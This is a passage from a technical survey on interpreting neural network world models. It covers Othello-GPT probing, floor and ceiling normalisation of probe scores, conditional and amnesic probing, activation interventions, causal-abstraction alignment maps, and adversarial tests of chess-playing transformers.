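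The recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues support this way of choosing. When these networks repeat a sequence, they receive each symbol they produce as the next input, which lets them subtract it and move on to the next symbol. A newly trained decoder of the same type recovered 98% of sequences from the 64-number vectors, but only 25% without the feedback. In networks of the same size trained without ever receiving their own output, a linear probe recovered 89% of sequences. The magnitude code appeared only in networks whose own decoder could subtract symbols one at a time, so an ordinary nonlinear probe would have been the wrong decoder for judging their vectors.

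It is less clear how many of the later layers $V$ should cover. If $V$ allowed everything the remaining layers could compute with suitable weights, then at the network's input it would include a decoder as deep as Othello-GPT, and such a decoder can evidently work out much of the board from the moves. Every probe would succeed before the network had computed anything. Limiting $V$ to what one layer can compute avoids this, but the limit is somewhat arbitrary. What the next layer could compute with other weights may also differ from what it does compute with its own. Testing what the layer actually uses requires interventions, and these raise a similar problem if the map between activations and board is unrestricted.

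### Breakout and Pong

Sometimes the choice of decoder hardly matters. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two networks that simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong by predicting the next screen image. One, IRIS, turns each image into 16 tokens and predicts them with a transformer. The other, DIAMOND, generates images by gradually removing noise. Zhang took the true positions of the ball and paddles from the game's memory, and trained linear and nonlinear probes on 10,000 frames per game. The scores are values of $R^2$, the share of the variance that a probe explains. For Breakout, the best layers gave:

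| Variable | IRIS, linear | IRIS, nonlinear | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Paddle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The paper's summary gives 0.06 as the largest difference between the two kinds of probe. That holds for IRIS, but for DIAMOND the difference reaches 0.10 on the ball's horizontal position. In Pong it is never more than 0.03. Either probe would support much the same conclusions about what these networks store, at least at their best layers. The paddle and score add little evidence, because a linear probe can read both almost perfectly from the raw pixels.

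One layer of DIAMOND is an apparent exception, but the linear probe there probably overfitted its training frames. In Breakout, that probe scored $-0.27$ for the ball's horizontal position and the nonlinear probe scored 0.91, from which Zhang concludes that the layer encodes the position nonlinearly. A linear probe that always guessed the average position would score about zero, so a probe that scores lower has generalised badly, and a better-fitted one might do much better. In Pong, a linear probe on the same layer scored 0.95.

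For the ball's vertical position in Breakout, however, adding a hidden layer to the probe makes little difference. Both kinds of probe leave around 40% of the variance unexplained in both networks. Zhang's probes use one frame at a time, so they may miss information the networks store across several frames. Another possibility is that the networks have no precise record of the ball's height. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

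## Reading a probe score: floors, ceilings and what a failure proves

In Breakout, Zhang's probes explained around 60% of the variance in the ball's height. We can't judge from that number alone whether the networks store the height well. It is a poor score if a single frame determines the height exactly, but if the height is easy to guess from the rest of the screen, the networks may have computed nothing about it themselves. In a preprint from October 2026, Garg proposes comparing every probe score with two reference scores, one achievable from simple facts about the input and one achievable from the full input.

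### A scale for probe scores

Let $T$ be the variable a researcher probes for, $O$ a set of simple facts about the input, and $I$ the full input. The floor is the best score anyone could reach from $O$ alone, and the ceiling is the best score anyone could reach from $I$. For numerical variables, with $R^2$ as the score, they are

$$\text{floor} = 1 - \frac{E[\text{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\text{Var}(T)}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = 1 - \frac{E[\text{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\text{Var}(T)}.$$

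$\text{Var}(T \mid O)$ is the variance left in $T$ for someone who already has $O$. The gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of the headroom that a probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

For categories such as the contents of a square, Garg uses accuracy instead of $R^2$. A weak probe can score below the floor, which makes $U$ negative. Only the part of a score above the floor is evidence that the activations contain information about $T$ beyond the simple facts.

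*MetaOthello* rescales its move-prediction scores for a similar reason. A loss of 2.0 nats (a nat is a unit of surprise equal to about 1.44 bits) is close to perfect when seven moves are legal and equally likely, but poor when only one is legal.

The headroom between floor and ceiling can vanish in two ways. First, the target may depend on little beyond the simple facts. In Othello, for example, a corner disc can't be trapped between two opposing discs, so it always keeps the colour of the player who placed it. A perfect score on corner discs is therefore no evidence that a network tracks flips. Second, the input may reveal too little about the target, as when a researcher cuts off the beginning of each game. The ceiling then falls towards the floor.

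Garg measured the effect of a falling ceiling with small transformers that combine the results of scientific studies. Each input gives an estimate and its sampling variance for each of 32 studies, and the network predicts the underlying effect. To weight the studies correctly, it has to infer how much the true effects differ between studies, which the input doesn't state. The probe's target was the logarithm of the total weight of the evidence. The floor used the sampling variances alone, and the ceiling used the estimates as well. When Garg changed the test data so that sampling noise dominated, the probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the normalised score went from 0.78 to 0.82. The new data contained less information about the target, and the network held about the same share of it, so the lower $R^2$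 doesn't show that the internal representation got worse.

### Othello without the flips

Garg tested Li and colleagues' released Othello network on 1,000 new games of random legal moves. The network's top prediction was legal in 99.94% of all positions and in 98.67% of positions after a pass, which the move list doesn't mark. This suggests the network usually works out whose turn it is, although late in the game a guess at any empty square has a fair chance of being legal.

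From each game Garg took eight random positions and all 64 squares. The split into 600 games for fitting, 200 for choosing between decoders and layers, and 200 for testing kept positions from the same game together. The ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. For the floor, Garg wrote three summaries of the moves, each adding to the one before, and none of them simulates a flip:

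- the move number and the square's location
- whether the square was among the last four moves, who played there, and how far it is from the latest move
- whether anyone has ever played on the square, who did, and how many moves ago

Garg trained several kinds of decoder on each summary and used the best one's score as the floor. The full summary describes the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour, so any room for a probe to score above that summary's floor comes from the flips.

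| Summary | Floor, black/white/empty | Nonlinear probe (0.892) | Linear probe (0.745) | Floor, mine/theirs/empty | Linear probe (0.986) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and location | 0.62 | 72% | 33% | 0.62 | 96% |
| Plus the last four moves | 0.66 | 68% | 24% | 0.66 | 96% |
| Plus who placed each disc | 0.80 | 45% | −30% | 0.81 | 92% |

The probe columns give the share of the headroom recovered, with the probe's accuracy at the top. Always guessing the most common label would score 0.46.

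Someone who knows who placed each disc but ignores every flip gets about 80% of the board right. The linear probe for black, white and empty gets 74.5%, which is better than the 46% from guessing but is no evidence that the network tracks flips. When the labels are "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white, a linear probe recovers 92% of the accuracy that knowing the flips adds.

The result for the linear black/white probe depends heavily on the decoder Garg uses to set the floor. The floor of 0.80 comes from gradient-boosted trees, which can combine facts nonlinearly. If the floor's decoder also has to be linear, the floor falls to 0.76, and the same probe's normalised score changes from −0.30 to −0.07. Linear decoders lower the mine/theirs floor much less, from 0.81 to 0.80. The black/white floor probably falls further for the same reason that the original probing failed. Garg's summary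 records who placed a disc relative to the player to move. To get black or white, a decoder has to combine that with whether the move number is odd or even, which a linear decoder can't do.

Both versions of the floor support the same conclusion about this probe, but the size of a normalised score means little unless the floor is reported with it. Garg recommends choosing the floor before looking at the probe scores, and reporting several nested floors when no single choice is obvious. A summary that included rule-of-thumb estimates of flips would raise the floor and lower every score in the table. The study is a single-author preprint and covers one Othello network.

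### What the activations add

Comparing a probe with a floor can make useful information look worthless. Suppose a network recorded only which squares are full and which discs now have a different colour from when they were placed. Without knowing who placed each disc, a probe could only guess between black and white, and would score about 73%, below the 80% floor. Yet the network would have stored exactly the information the floor lacks, and someone who also had a record of who placed each disc could work out the whole board.

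*Conditional probing* avoids this problem by training one probe on the simple facts together with the activations and another on the simple facts alone. With $H$ for the activations and zeros in their place for the second probe, the gain is

$$\text{gain} = \text{score}(O, H) - \text{score}(O, 0).$$

The activations then need to contribute only what the simple facts leave out. In the example just given, a probe with a hidden layer would gain about 0.20. A linear probe would again gain nothing, because a disc's colour is the product of its original colour and whether it has changed.

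*Conditional probing* uses the method to test Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that probes read parts of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second because word identities are easier to read from the first. In the plain comparison with the input layer, the first layer has 0.20 bits of usable information about parts of speech and the second has 0.16. In the conditional version, the figures are 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent difference came from information that the input layer already held. In the larger language model RoBERTa, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers, but conditional probing found that the part not available from the input layer persisted much deeper into the network.

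Garg applied conditional probing to Othello-GPT, with the placement record as the simple facts and linear probes throughout:

| Input to the linear probe | Black/white/empty | Mine/theirs/empty |
|---|---|---|
| Placement record | 0.768 | 0.808 |
| Activations | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| Both | 0.767 | 0.989 |
| Gain from adding the activations | −0.001 | 0.180 |

The conditional gains agree with the normalised scores. A linear probe for black and white gets nothing from the activations beyond what the placement record provides. With "mine" and "theirs" as labels, the activations supply nearly everything the placement record leaves out. The two columns use neighbouring layers, the best one for each set of labels, but that can't explain a difference this large. So a probe can have zero gain even when the network tracks nearly every flip.

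Conditional probing has no ceiling, so a lower score could mean either a worse representation or poorer data. In the experiment with scientific studies, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 when the data changed. With linear decoders for every quantity, the headroom between floor and ceiling also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the share of it recovered stayed at 0.95.

### The missing 55%

The nonlinear black/white probe recovered 45% of the headroom above the placement floor. Other results for the same network show that it does not lack the other 55% of what the flips contribute.

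The colours follow from ownership and the player to move. Garg's linear probe gets the ownership labels right on 98.6% of squares. Baldwin's probe for the player to move was right more than 99% of the time, on another Othello network. If a decoder gets the turn wrong in 1% of positions, it reverses the colour of every disc there but still gets the empty squares right. The expected accuracy for black, white and empty is then

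$$0.99 \times 0.986 + 0.01 \times 0.46 \approx 0.98,$$

or about 90% of the headroom. The activations therefore hold about twice as much of what the flips contribute as the nonlinear probe recovered.

The probe fell short because of both the labels and the amount of training data. Garg's nonlinear probe has two hidden layers, of 256 and 128 units, which give it about 164,000 weights per square, and Garg had about 4,700 positions per square to train it on. A linear probe has only 1,536 weights per square. Nanda and colleagues trained theirs on 3.5 million games, although the probes stopped improving after about 100,000 samples, and *MetaOthello* used 100,000 games for its probes.

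The probe fell short because it had to learn from a few thousand positions, separately for every square, that colour depends on both ownership and turn. Neither the small training set nor the black/white labels were enough to cause the shortfall alone. With the labels "mine" and "theirs", the same kind of nonlinear probe scored 0.985 on the same 1,000 games. Nanda and colleagues list an accuracy of 98.7% for a nonlinear probe with black/white labels on this network, which would be about 93% of Garg's headroom. Garg therefore calls the probe accuracies and normalised scores lower bounds.

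A normalised score measures how much of the headroom a particular probe recovered after a particular amount of training. The headroom depends on the data, but a failure to recover all of it can be due to the network or the probe.

### What a failed probe proves

A probe score at the floor doesn't show whether a network represents a property or lacks it. Garg examined published probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations. The probes reached accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, but a simple classifier that counted words and letter combinations in the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98. Language models had played the users in the test conversations, so the text itself revealed the attributes they were assigned. Garg concludes that the accuracies can neither establish nor rule out that the chatbot represents its user.

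How far a failure should change someone's mind depends on how often the probe would fail if the network did hold the state. Call this the miss rate, $m$. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the experiment, that the state is missing. If the probe always fails when the state is missing, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{missing} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1 - \pi)\,m}.$$

"Missing" has to mean that no decoder in a stated class can recover the information, where the class might be everything that one further layer of the network could compute. Requiring that no decoder at all could recover it would be too strict, because transformers almost never give two different move histories exactly the same activations. A probe "fails" if it doesn't beat the placement floor, as should happen when the network lacks the flips. If any score above 0.46 counted as a success, the linear black/white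 probe would pass without detecting a single flip.

| Miss rate | Missing, if the odds were even before | Missing, if the probability was 0.1 before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

Suppose the odds are even that a network lacks some part of the board, and a probe fails to find that part. If the probe would miss it half the time when it is present, the failure raises the probability of absence only to 0.67. If the probe would miss it 5% of the time, the probability rises to 0.95. If the probe would fail whether or not the part is present, the probability stays at 0.5.

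A linear black/white probe on Othello-GPT fails if the network stores whose turn it is and whether each disc belongs to the player to move. It also fails if the network stores no colours at all, so its failure is not evidence that the colours are missing.

In 2022 nobody knew which code the network used, so a fair miss rate would have been an average over the plausible codes. Suppose a researcher believes that a network which holds the colours stores them as black and white along some set of directions with probability 0.5, as ownership and turn with probability 0.45, and in some other form with probability 0.05. A linear black/white probe would find only the first code, so its miss rate is 0.5. If the researcher also trains a linear probe for "mine" and "theirs", which takes about as much compute to train as the first, both probes miss the colours only when the network uses some other form,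 and the miss rate drops to 0.05. If the researcher started with a probability of 0.5 that the network lacks the colours, a failure would raise it to 0.67 with the first probe alone and to 0.95 with both.

More failures don't strengthen the case for absence if they share a cause. If two probes each have a 0.5 chance of missing state that is present, and their misses are independent, the joint miss rate is 0.25 and the probability of absence after both fail is 0.80. If both miss it for the same reason, the joint miss rate is still 0.5. Li and colleagues' linear probes did badly at all eight layers, but the labels were wrong at every layer, so the later failures added very little evidence to the first.

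The starting probability matters too. Othello-GPT almost never predicts an illegal move, and it is hard to see how it could do that without tracking which discs belong to which player. Someone who therefore starts with a probability of 0.1 that the colours are missing should raise it only to 0.69 after a probe with a 5% miss rate fails to find them.

### Planting a known answer

The miss rates above are guesses, but researchers can measure them by running the probe on activations whose contents they chose. They need some activations that encode the whole board in an unfamiliar form (a planted re-encoding) and others that leave out a known part of it (a planted omission).

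The easiest version to run needs no trained network. For each position in a set of ordinary games, a program records 129 numbers: whether each of the 64 squares is full, who owns each disc relative to the player to move, and whose turn it is. It multiplies this list by a random matrix to get a vector of 512 numbers, the same length as Othello-GPT's, and adds some noise. If the noise is small, the result is a re-encoded board by construction. The researcher then trains the usual probe on these vectors, with the same labels, number of games and stopping rule as the real experiment. Each failure to beat the floor counts as a miss, and a linear black/white probe would miss every time.

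This control would also help explain the nonlinear probe's score of 0.892. If the same probe, trained on 4,700 planted positions per square, also scored about 0.89 on vectors known to contain every colour, the probe could account for the whole shortfall. If it scored 0.98, the network's own activations would be harder to read than the planted ones, and the reason would need investigating.

For a planted omission, the program sets the ownership numbers for some squares to zero and leaves everything else in place. The probe should now fail on those squares, though it may still beat an even guess between black and white because neighbouring discs often have the same colour. Its score on the omitted squares therefore shows how much it can infer from the rest of the board. A probe of real activations has to beat that score before it counts as evidence that the network stores those squares.

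The omitted information must not be recoverable from what remains. If the researcher leaves out only the number for whose turn it is, the number of full squares still reveals the turn unless someone has passed. A sufficiently strong probe could count the full squares, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the probe had found something that wasn't there.

Random vectors test the probe but not the choice of layer or token position, and real activations are messier. A more realistic control requires a test network with known contents. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the researcher knows in advance what each part computes. Its example programs count tokens, sort lists and check parentheses. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 transformers with known internal structure, 85 of which follow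 programs from Tracr. These networks get their weights from training instead of a compiler. The researchers assign steps of the program to parts of the network, then train the network until swapping a part's activations between two inputs has the same effect as swapping the values of the corresponding step. *InterpBench* uses the networks to evaluate methods that search for circuits, but the same approach could produce test cases for board probes.

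A researcher could, for example, write one program that tracks ownership and turn, and another that records the moves but never works out which discs flip. The activations of the second program's network would contain the list of moves but no computed board. A probe that still produced the right colours must have replayed the game itself. Hewitt and Liang's random labels can't show this.

If a probe passes the omission control a share $f$ of the time when it should fail, the probability that the state is missing after a failure becomes

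$$P(\text{missing} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{\pi(1-f)}{\pi(1-f) + (1-\pi)\,m}.$$

With even odds, a miss rate of 0.05 and $f = 0.1$, this is still 0.95. False passes make successes less trustworthy but hardly weaken the evidence from a failure.

Measuring a low miss rate takes many planted networks. One miss in 20 gives an estimate of 0.05, but the true rate could easily be 0.2, and the probability of absence would then be 0.83 instead of 0.95. A researcher needs 59 planted re-encodings with no misses to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 0.05, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. The miss rate also varies between squares and positions. Li and colleagues found that nonlinear probes of moderate size read a square best when its contents had stayed the same for some time but not too long, so a rate measured on settled discs may be too low for discs that have just flipped.

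The calculation also covers only the codes that someone thought to plant. A researcher in 2022 might have planted dozens of black-and-white boards, each along different random directions. A newly trained linear probe would have read them all, giving a measured miss rate close to zero. When the same probe then failed on Othello-GPT, the formula would have given a probability above 0.95 that the colours were missing, although the network was storing them as "mine" and "theirs".

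## Tests by intervention and by behaviour

Researchers can test what the network does with the board instead of refining their probes. They can intervene on the activations or compare the moves the network predicts after different histories.

### Flipping and erasing discs in Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues tested their edits on 1,000 positions, each with one disc to change. They ran the moves so far through Othello-GPT and changed the vector at the latest move until their nonlinear probe read the disc in its new colour. Each step adjusts the activations, not the probe's weights, to reduce the probe's error:

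$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

$B'$ is the altered board, $p$ the probe, $L$ its error and $\alpha$ the step size. After several such steps, they ran the next layer, edited its output the same way, and continued to the last layer.

If $N$ moves are legal on the altered board, the score counts the illegal moves among the network's $N$ most probable moves, plus the legal moves missing from them. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one, so it adds two errors. In the position after C4, C3, turning the disc on D4 black leaves Black with five legal moves: B2, C2, E6, F5 and F6. An unedited network ranks the old legal moves C2, D3, E6 and F5 highest, and its fifth choice is more or less arbitrary. If the fifth is also illegal, the network makes four errors, because D3 and the fifth move are wrong and B2 and F6 are missing.

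Nanda and colleagues used the same test but simply added a fixed vector to the activations at each layer, pointing towards "mine", "theirs" or "empty". The table gives the average number of errors per position:

| Change to the board | No edit | Nonlinear edit, black/white/empty | Added vector, mine/theirs/empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

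Since errors come in pairs, an average of 0.10 errors means at most 5 positions in 100 contained an error. In a separate run on 1,000 positions after move 30, adding the vector reduced the average from 1.99 errors to 0.11.

Li and colleagues also tried 1,000 altered boards that no legal game can reach, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. A network that had only memorised which moves tend to follow familiar positions could hardly have done this.

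Both edits work, although one relies on black and white and the other on mine and theirs. With $d$ for a disc's colour, $r$ for its ownership and $m$ for the player to move, $d = rm$, so as long as the turn stays the same,

$$\Delta d = m\,\Delta r.$$

The two edits therefore make the same change to the board. The experiment shows that the network uses the colours when it predicts moves, but it does not show which labels describe how the network stores them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that more than one map can match a detailed causal model to a simpler one. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), agreement under interventions also does not determine where each variable is in the detailed model.

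The simplicity of the vector edit does favour the relative labels, because the same "mine" vector works on both players' turns. If the network stores only ownership and turn, no fixed "black" vector can work on both, since it would have to push towards "mine" on Black's turns and towards "theirs" on White's. The nonlinear edit avoids this problem because its direction depends on the position.

### Swapping and erasing

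Adding a vector can push the activations to values that no game produces. Interchange interventions reduce this risk. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define them as interventions that fix a variable at the value it would take for a different input. The network itself produces the copied value on the other input, though the combination with the remaining activations may be new.

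If two histories lead to boards that differ in one disc, a researcher can copy an entire vector from one to the other. If the boards differ in more ways, the researcher has to copy only the part that stands for the disc in question. Take the two five-move histories from earlier, F5, D6, C3, D3, C4 and D3, C3, F5, D6, C4, which fill the same squares but leave opposite colours on C3 and D3. Suppose $w$ is a direction of length 1 along which the network stores the ownership of C3, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the vectors at the last move of each history. The edit is

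$$x_1' = x_1 + (w \cdot x_2 - w \cdot x_1)\,w.$$

It is White's turn, and the legal moves are:

| Board | Legal moves for White |
|---|---|
| First history (C3 black, D3 white) | B3, B5, F3, F4, G5, G6 |
| Second history (C3 white, D3 black) | B3, C5, D2, E3, F3, F4, F6, G5 |
| First history with C3 copied from the second | B3, B5, C5, F3, F4, F6, G5, G6 |

If $w$ encodes who owns C3 and the later layers use it, C5 and F6 should join the predicted moves, but D2 and E3 should not, because they need a black disc on D3. This expected list differs from the list for either original history, so the edit can't succeed by copying a finished list of moves from one history to the other.

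A blunter test removes a variable and checks whether the output suffers. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) call this amnesic probing. They train a linear probe for the variable, project the activations so that nothing remains along the directions the probe reads, and train a new probe on what is left. They repeat this until no linear probe beats guessing. For a single direction $w$ of length 1, the projection is

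$$x' = x - (w \cdot x)\,w.$$

Deleting almost anything from a network can harm its output, so a deletion has to be compared with deleting the same number of random directions. A swap needs this control less because researchers can predict which moves should appear after it.

Amnesic probing also depends on the labels. In the two-disc example, a network stores $m$, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the best linear probe for the colour of disc 1 gives all three numbers zero weight. The procedure therefore removes nothing and the output stays the same, so a researcher might conclude that the network doesn't use the colour. With "mine" and "theirs" as labels, it would delete $r_1$, and a network that needed the colour would start making mistakes.

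### When an edit changes nothing

In Othello-GPT itself, a single edit could easily have produced a false negative. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 after the fifth layer, but the sixth layer restored the old colour. The change lasted only after they repeated the edit in later layers. They expected something like this, because they edit only the vector at the latest move, and later layers still take in information from the unedited vectors of earlier moves.

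Nanda and colleagues likewise found that the predictions changed only if they edited enough layers. They suggest that information earlier layers wrote into the residual stream may survive the edit, or that the network compensates for it, as some language models do after researchers disable part of them. Anyone who had edited only one layer would probably have concluded that Othello-GPT stores a board it does not use.

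Backup copies can hide a variable from intervention tests, even if the output depends completely on it. Suppose a network stores a disc's colour three times and a later layer uses the majority value. Flipping any one copy doesn't change the output, so three separate experiments would all give null results, even though flipping two copies at once would reverse the output.

An edit can also come too late to change the network's predicted moves. After Othello-GPT's last layer, no layers remain to compute which lines of discs can be outflanked on the altered board. The edit may also have no effect because flipping the chosen disc leaves the legal moves unchanged.

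A null result from an intervention shows only that a particular change to particular layers did not alter the output in the positions tested. It is more informative if the same method succeeds on a variable the network is known to use, and if the researcher has edited every layer and every earlier move where a copy could be stored. As with a failed probe, the strength of this evidence depends on how often the test would miss information that is present.

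### Maps that can match any network to any algorithm

Intervention tests can also err in the other direction, because a test with enough freedom can succeed on a network that doesn't work in the way being tested for. The problem arises in causal abstraction, a framework for deciding whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named intermediate variables, such as the colour of C3, and assigns a part of the network to each. The network implements the algorithm if swapping a part between two inputs always has the same effect on the output as swapping the corresponding variable.

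Variables rarely sit in single neurons, so researchers first send the activations through a reversible function $\phi$, called an alignment map. They swap some of the resulting coordinates and then convert everything back. With $h_1$ for the activations under edit, $h_2$ for those of the other input, and $S$ for the operation that replaces the chosen coordinates of its first argument with those of its second,

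$$h_1' = \phi^{-1}\big(S(\phi(h_1), \phi(h_2))\big).$$

Researchers usually train $\phi$ so that as many swaps as possible produce the correct output. The success rate on new swaps is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, some map will match any network to any algorithm. The proof needs five assumptions:

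- the possible inputs are countable
- different inputs have different activations at every layer
- at every layer, some activations lead to each possible output
- the order of the algorithm's steps fits the order of the layers
- the network solves the task

The second assumption is the property that Nikolaou and colleagues proved for transformers, and the others are not demanding either.

Roughly, the map works because the activations identify the input. It can recover the input from them, run the algorithm itself, and write the algorithm's variables into the coordinates. After a swap, the inverse map can look up the answer the algorithm would now give and return activations that lead to it. For Othello, $\phi$ would replay the game to compute the board, and $\phi^{-1}$ would apply the rules for legal moves to the changed board. A strong probe that replays the game raises the same problem,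 but here the researcher's function, rather than the network, also uses the board to find the legal moves.

The experiments include networks that can't do the task, a case the theorem doesn't cover. In one task, a network sees two pairs of short vectors and has to decide whether the vectors are equal in both pairs or neither, rather than in only one. Sutter and colleagues trained a small three-layer network to do this almost perfectly, then tested how well it matched an algorithm that checks each pair separately. With linear maps, the match was much worse at the third layer than at earlier layers, which suggests that the variables are easier to find early in the network. With nonlinear maps, it was nearly perfect at every layer. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still gave a match of over 80%.

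They also tested Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The models read sentences in which one of two named people gives or says something to the other, and have to name the recipient. The algorithm looks at the order of the names. Nonlinear maps matched it perfectly to models of every size with random weights. They also matched it, less accurately, to the two smallest trained models, which never learn the task. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly at every stage of training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

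For one algorithm, which starts by copying the first vector into a variable, the match stayed around 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was too small, since the vector does seem to be present in the activations.

They also point out the main limit of their theorem, which proves that a perfect map exists but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Such a map amounts to extreme overfitting. When they tested the language-model maps on names absent from training, accuracy was low. But the maps in the main experiments generalised to new examples, so an ordinary test set isn't enough to detect such maps.

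Geiger and colleagues connect the question of which maps to allow to an older debate. On early philosophical accounts, a physical system computes something if its states can be mapped onto the states of a program. Many philosophers later came to see this as too lax because of a series of "triviality arguments". Geiger and colleagues argue that such questions are best explored together with generalisation and prediction, which is consistent with the result with the unfamiliar names.

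Allowing only linear maps blocks the theorem, but it assumes that the network's code is linear, which is often what the researcher wants to find out. Linear maps can also mislead, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show. A small example makes the mechanism clear. Suppose a network has to name the colour of disc 1. It stores that colour as $x_1 = \pm 1$ and the colour of disc 2 as $x_2 = \pm 2$, with black positive, and its later layers ignore $x_2$. A researcher rotates the two numbers by 45 degrees:

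$$u = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

In one position both discs are white, and in another disc 1 is white and disc 2 is black. Their values of $u$ are $-3/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/\sqrt{2}$. Copying the second value into the first position, where $v = 1/\sqrt{2}$, gives $x_1 = (u + v)/\sqrt{2} = 1$. The network now outputs "black", although disc 1 is white in both positions. The rotation has carried the difference in disc 2 into the number that the later layers read, which makes disc 2 falsely appear to control the output. *Parasite Features* reports such false connections in language models, for grammatical agreement and for two-digit addition.

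Both objections apply much less to the edits to Othello-GPT. The probes were trained on boards, not on the legal moves later used as the test, so training could not have fitted them to the output. Li and colleagues did choose which layers to edit by what worked best, but that is a single setting, which leaves far less room for fitting than a trained map. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc by pushing the activations along the same direction they used to read it. In the example with the false connection, pushing along the direction for disc 2 would have no effect. The edits also worked on unreachable boards, which is evidence of generalisation that a look-up table would lack.

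### Same board, same continuations

A researcher who looks only at histories and predicted moves needs no map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) test whether a network's predictions group histories the same way the true states do in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*.

The compression test compares histories that lead to the same state. The sequence C4, C3, D3 produces the same board as D3, C3, C4, and White then has only two legal moves, C5 and E3. A network fails the test if it predicts E3 after one history but not the other, or if its predictions diverge later in the game.

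The distinction test compares histories that lead to different states. After the two five-move histories above, B5 and G6 are legal only on the first board, while C5, D2, E3 and F6 are legal only on the second. A network that recorded only which squares are full would predict the same moves for both boards and fail the test. Some pairs of boards have the same legal next moves but allow different moves later, so the test compares whole continuations. It measures how many of the true differences appear in the network's predictions, and how many of the predicted differences are true. The test cannot distinguish two boards that allow exactly the same continuations.

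The result doesn't depend on how the network encodes the board. If one network stores black and white and another stores mine and theirs, but both always predict the same moves, every behavioural test gives them the same score. (The inductive bias probe of Vafa, Chang and colleagues makes a related comparison after further training.)

If a network's predictions differ in the right way across many new pairs of boards, this behaviour proves that the network carries the relevant part of the position in some form.

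The tests need a rule for when a network counts as allowing a move, because a softmax gives every move some probability. A cut-off of 1% works well for Othello-GPT's random games, where all legal moves are equally likely. But a network trained on expert games may give a legal blunder less than 1%, and the test would then count the move as disallowed even if the network encodes that it is legal.

### Chess games that lead a network into mistakes

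Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the cut-off by looking only at the network's most probable move. They trained 24 chess networks on six sets of games with four training methods. A program then played legal moves as White against each network to try to provoke an illegal reply. The most effective strategy was to choose the move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

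One network, trained on 10 million random games, made legal moves 99.86% of the time in ordinary test games, but it broke the rules in 97.2% of games against this opponent. Roughly half of these failures were false announcements that the game was over, which need not involve a misplaced piece. A network trained on 16 million human games was more robust in games that started normally. When games started with 60 random legal moves, the opponent's success rate rose by 48 percentage points to 86%.

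To test whether the networks rely on an internal board, Balogh and Jelasity trained linear probes on the last layer and had White choose the move that most increased the probe's error. This worked in 54.1% of games against the network trained on 10 million random games, while playing at random worked in 67.3%. They also found that, in every network, the change in activations that would most reduce the probe's error was almost perpendicular to the change that would most reduce the error in the next move. They conclude that the boards their probes extract have no causal role in most of the networks' predictions.

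The probes use absolute labels, so a white knight has the same label on both players' turns. If these networks store "my knight" and "their knight" instead, a linear probe has the same problem as the early ones on Othello-GPT. In chess, it can still guess many colours because each side's pieces tend to stay on their own half of the board. But even if a network always uses a relative board, a move that makes the probe guess wrong won't necessarily cause an error in the network, and improving the probe's guess won't necessarily improve the network's next move.

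Balogh and Jelasity defend the labels by arguing that their probes are about as accurate as Karvonen's, which used relative labels. That is true of the probes they trained together with the networks, which got 98% to 100% of squares right. The probes they trained on finished networks got 82% to 97% right, compared with up to 99.6% for Karvonen's.

The choice of layer is a separate problem, because a network that uses a board to find legal moves has to do so before the last layer is finished and may no longer be using the board by then. Balogh and Jelasity did not edit the activations at any layer. Their results support the narrower conclusion that the absolute board that a linear probe reads from the last layer has little influence on the predicted move. Repeating the experiment with relative labels and with edits in the middle layers would show whether the networks use a board in another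 form.

The objection about labels is weaker for the networks trained to predict both moves and the board. Their training put an absolute, linearly readable board in the last layer, but they still broke the rules about as often as the others.

Illegal moves only partly show what went wrong. A network that tries to move a piece from an empty square evidently has the position wrong. But one of the most common errors was moving a piece that was not free to move, for example because the king was in check, and a network that represents the board correctly can still make that mistake if it hasn't learned the rule. Many networks also became unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest training games, which may have more to do with the length of the input than with keeping track of the pieces.

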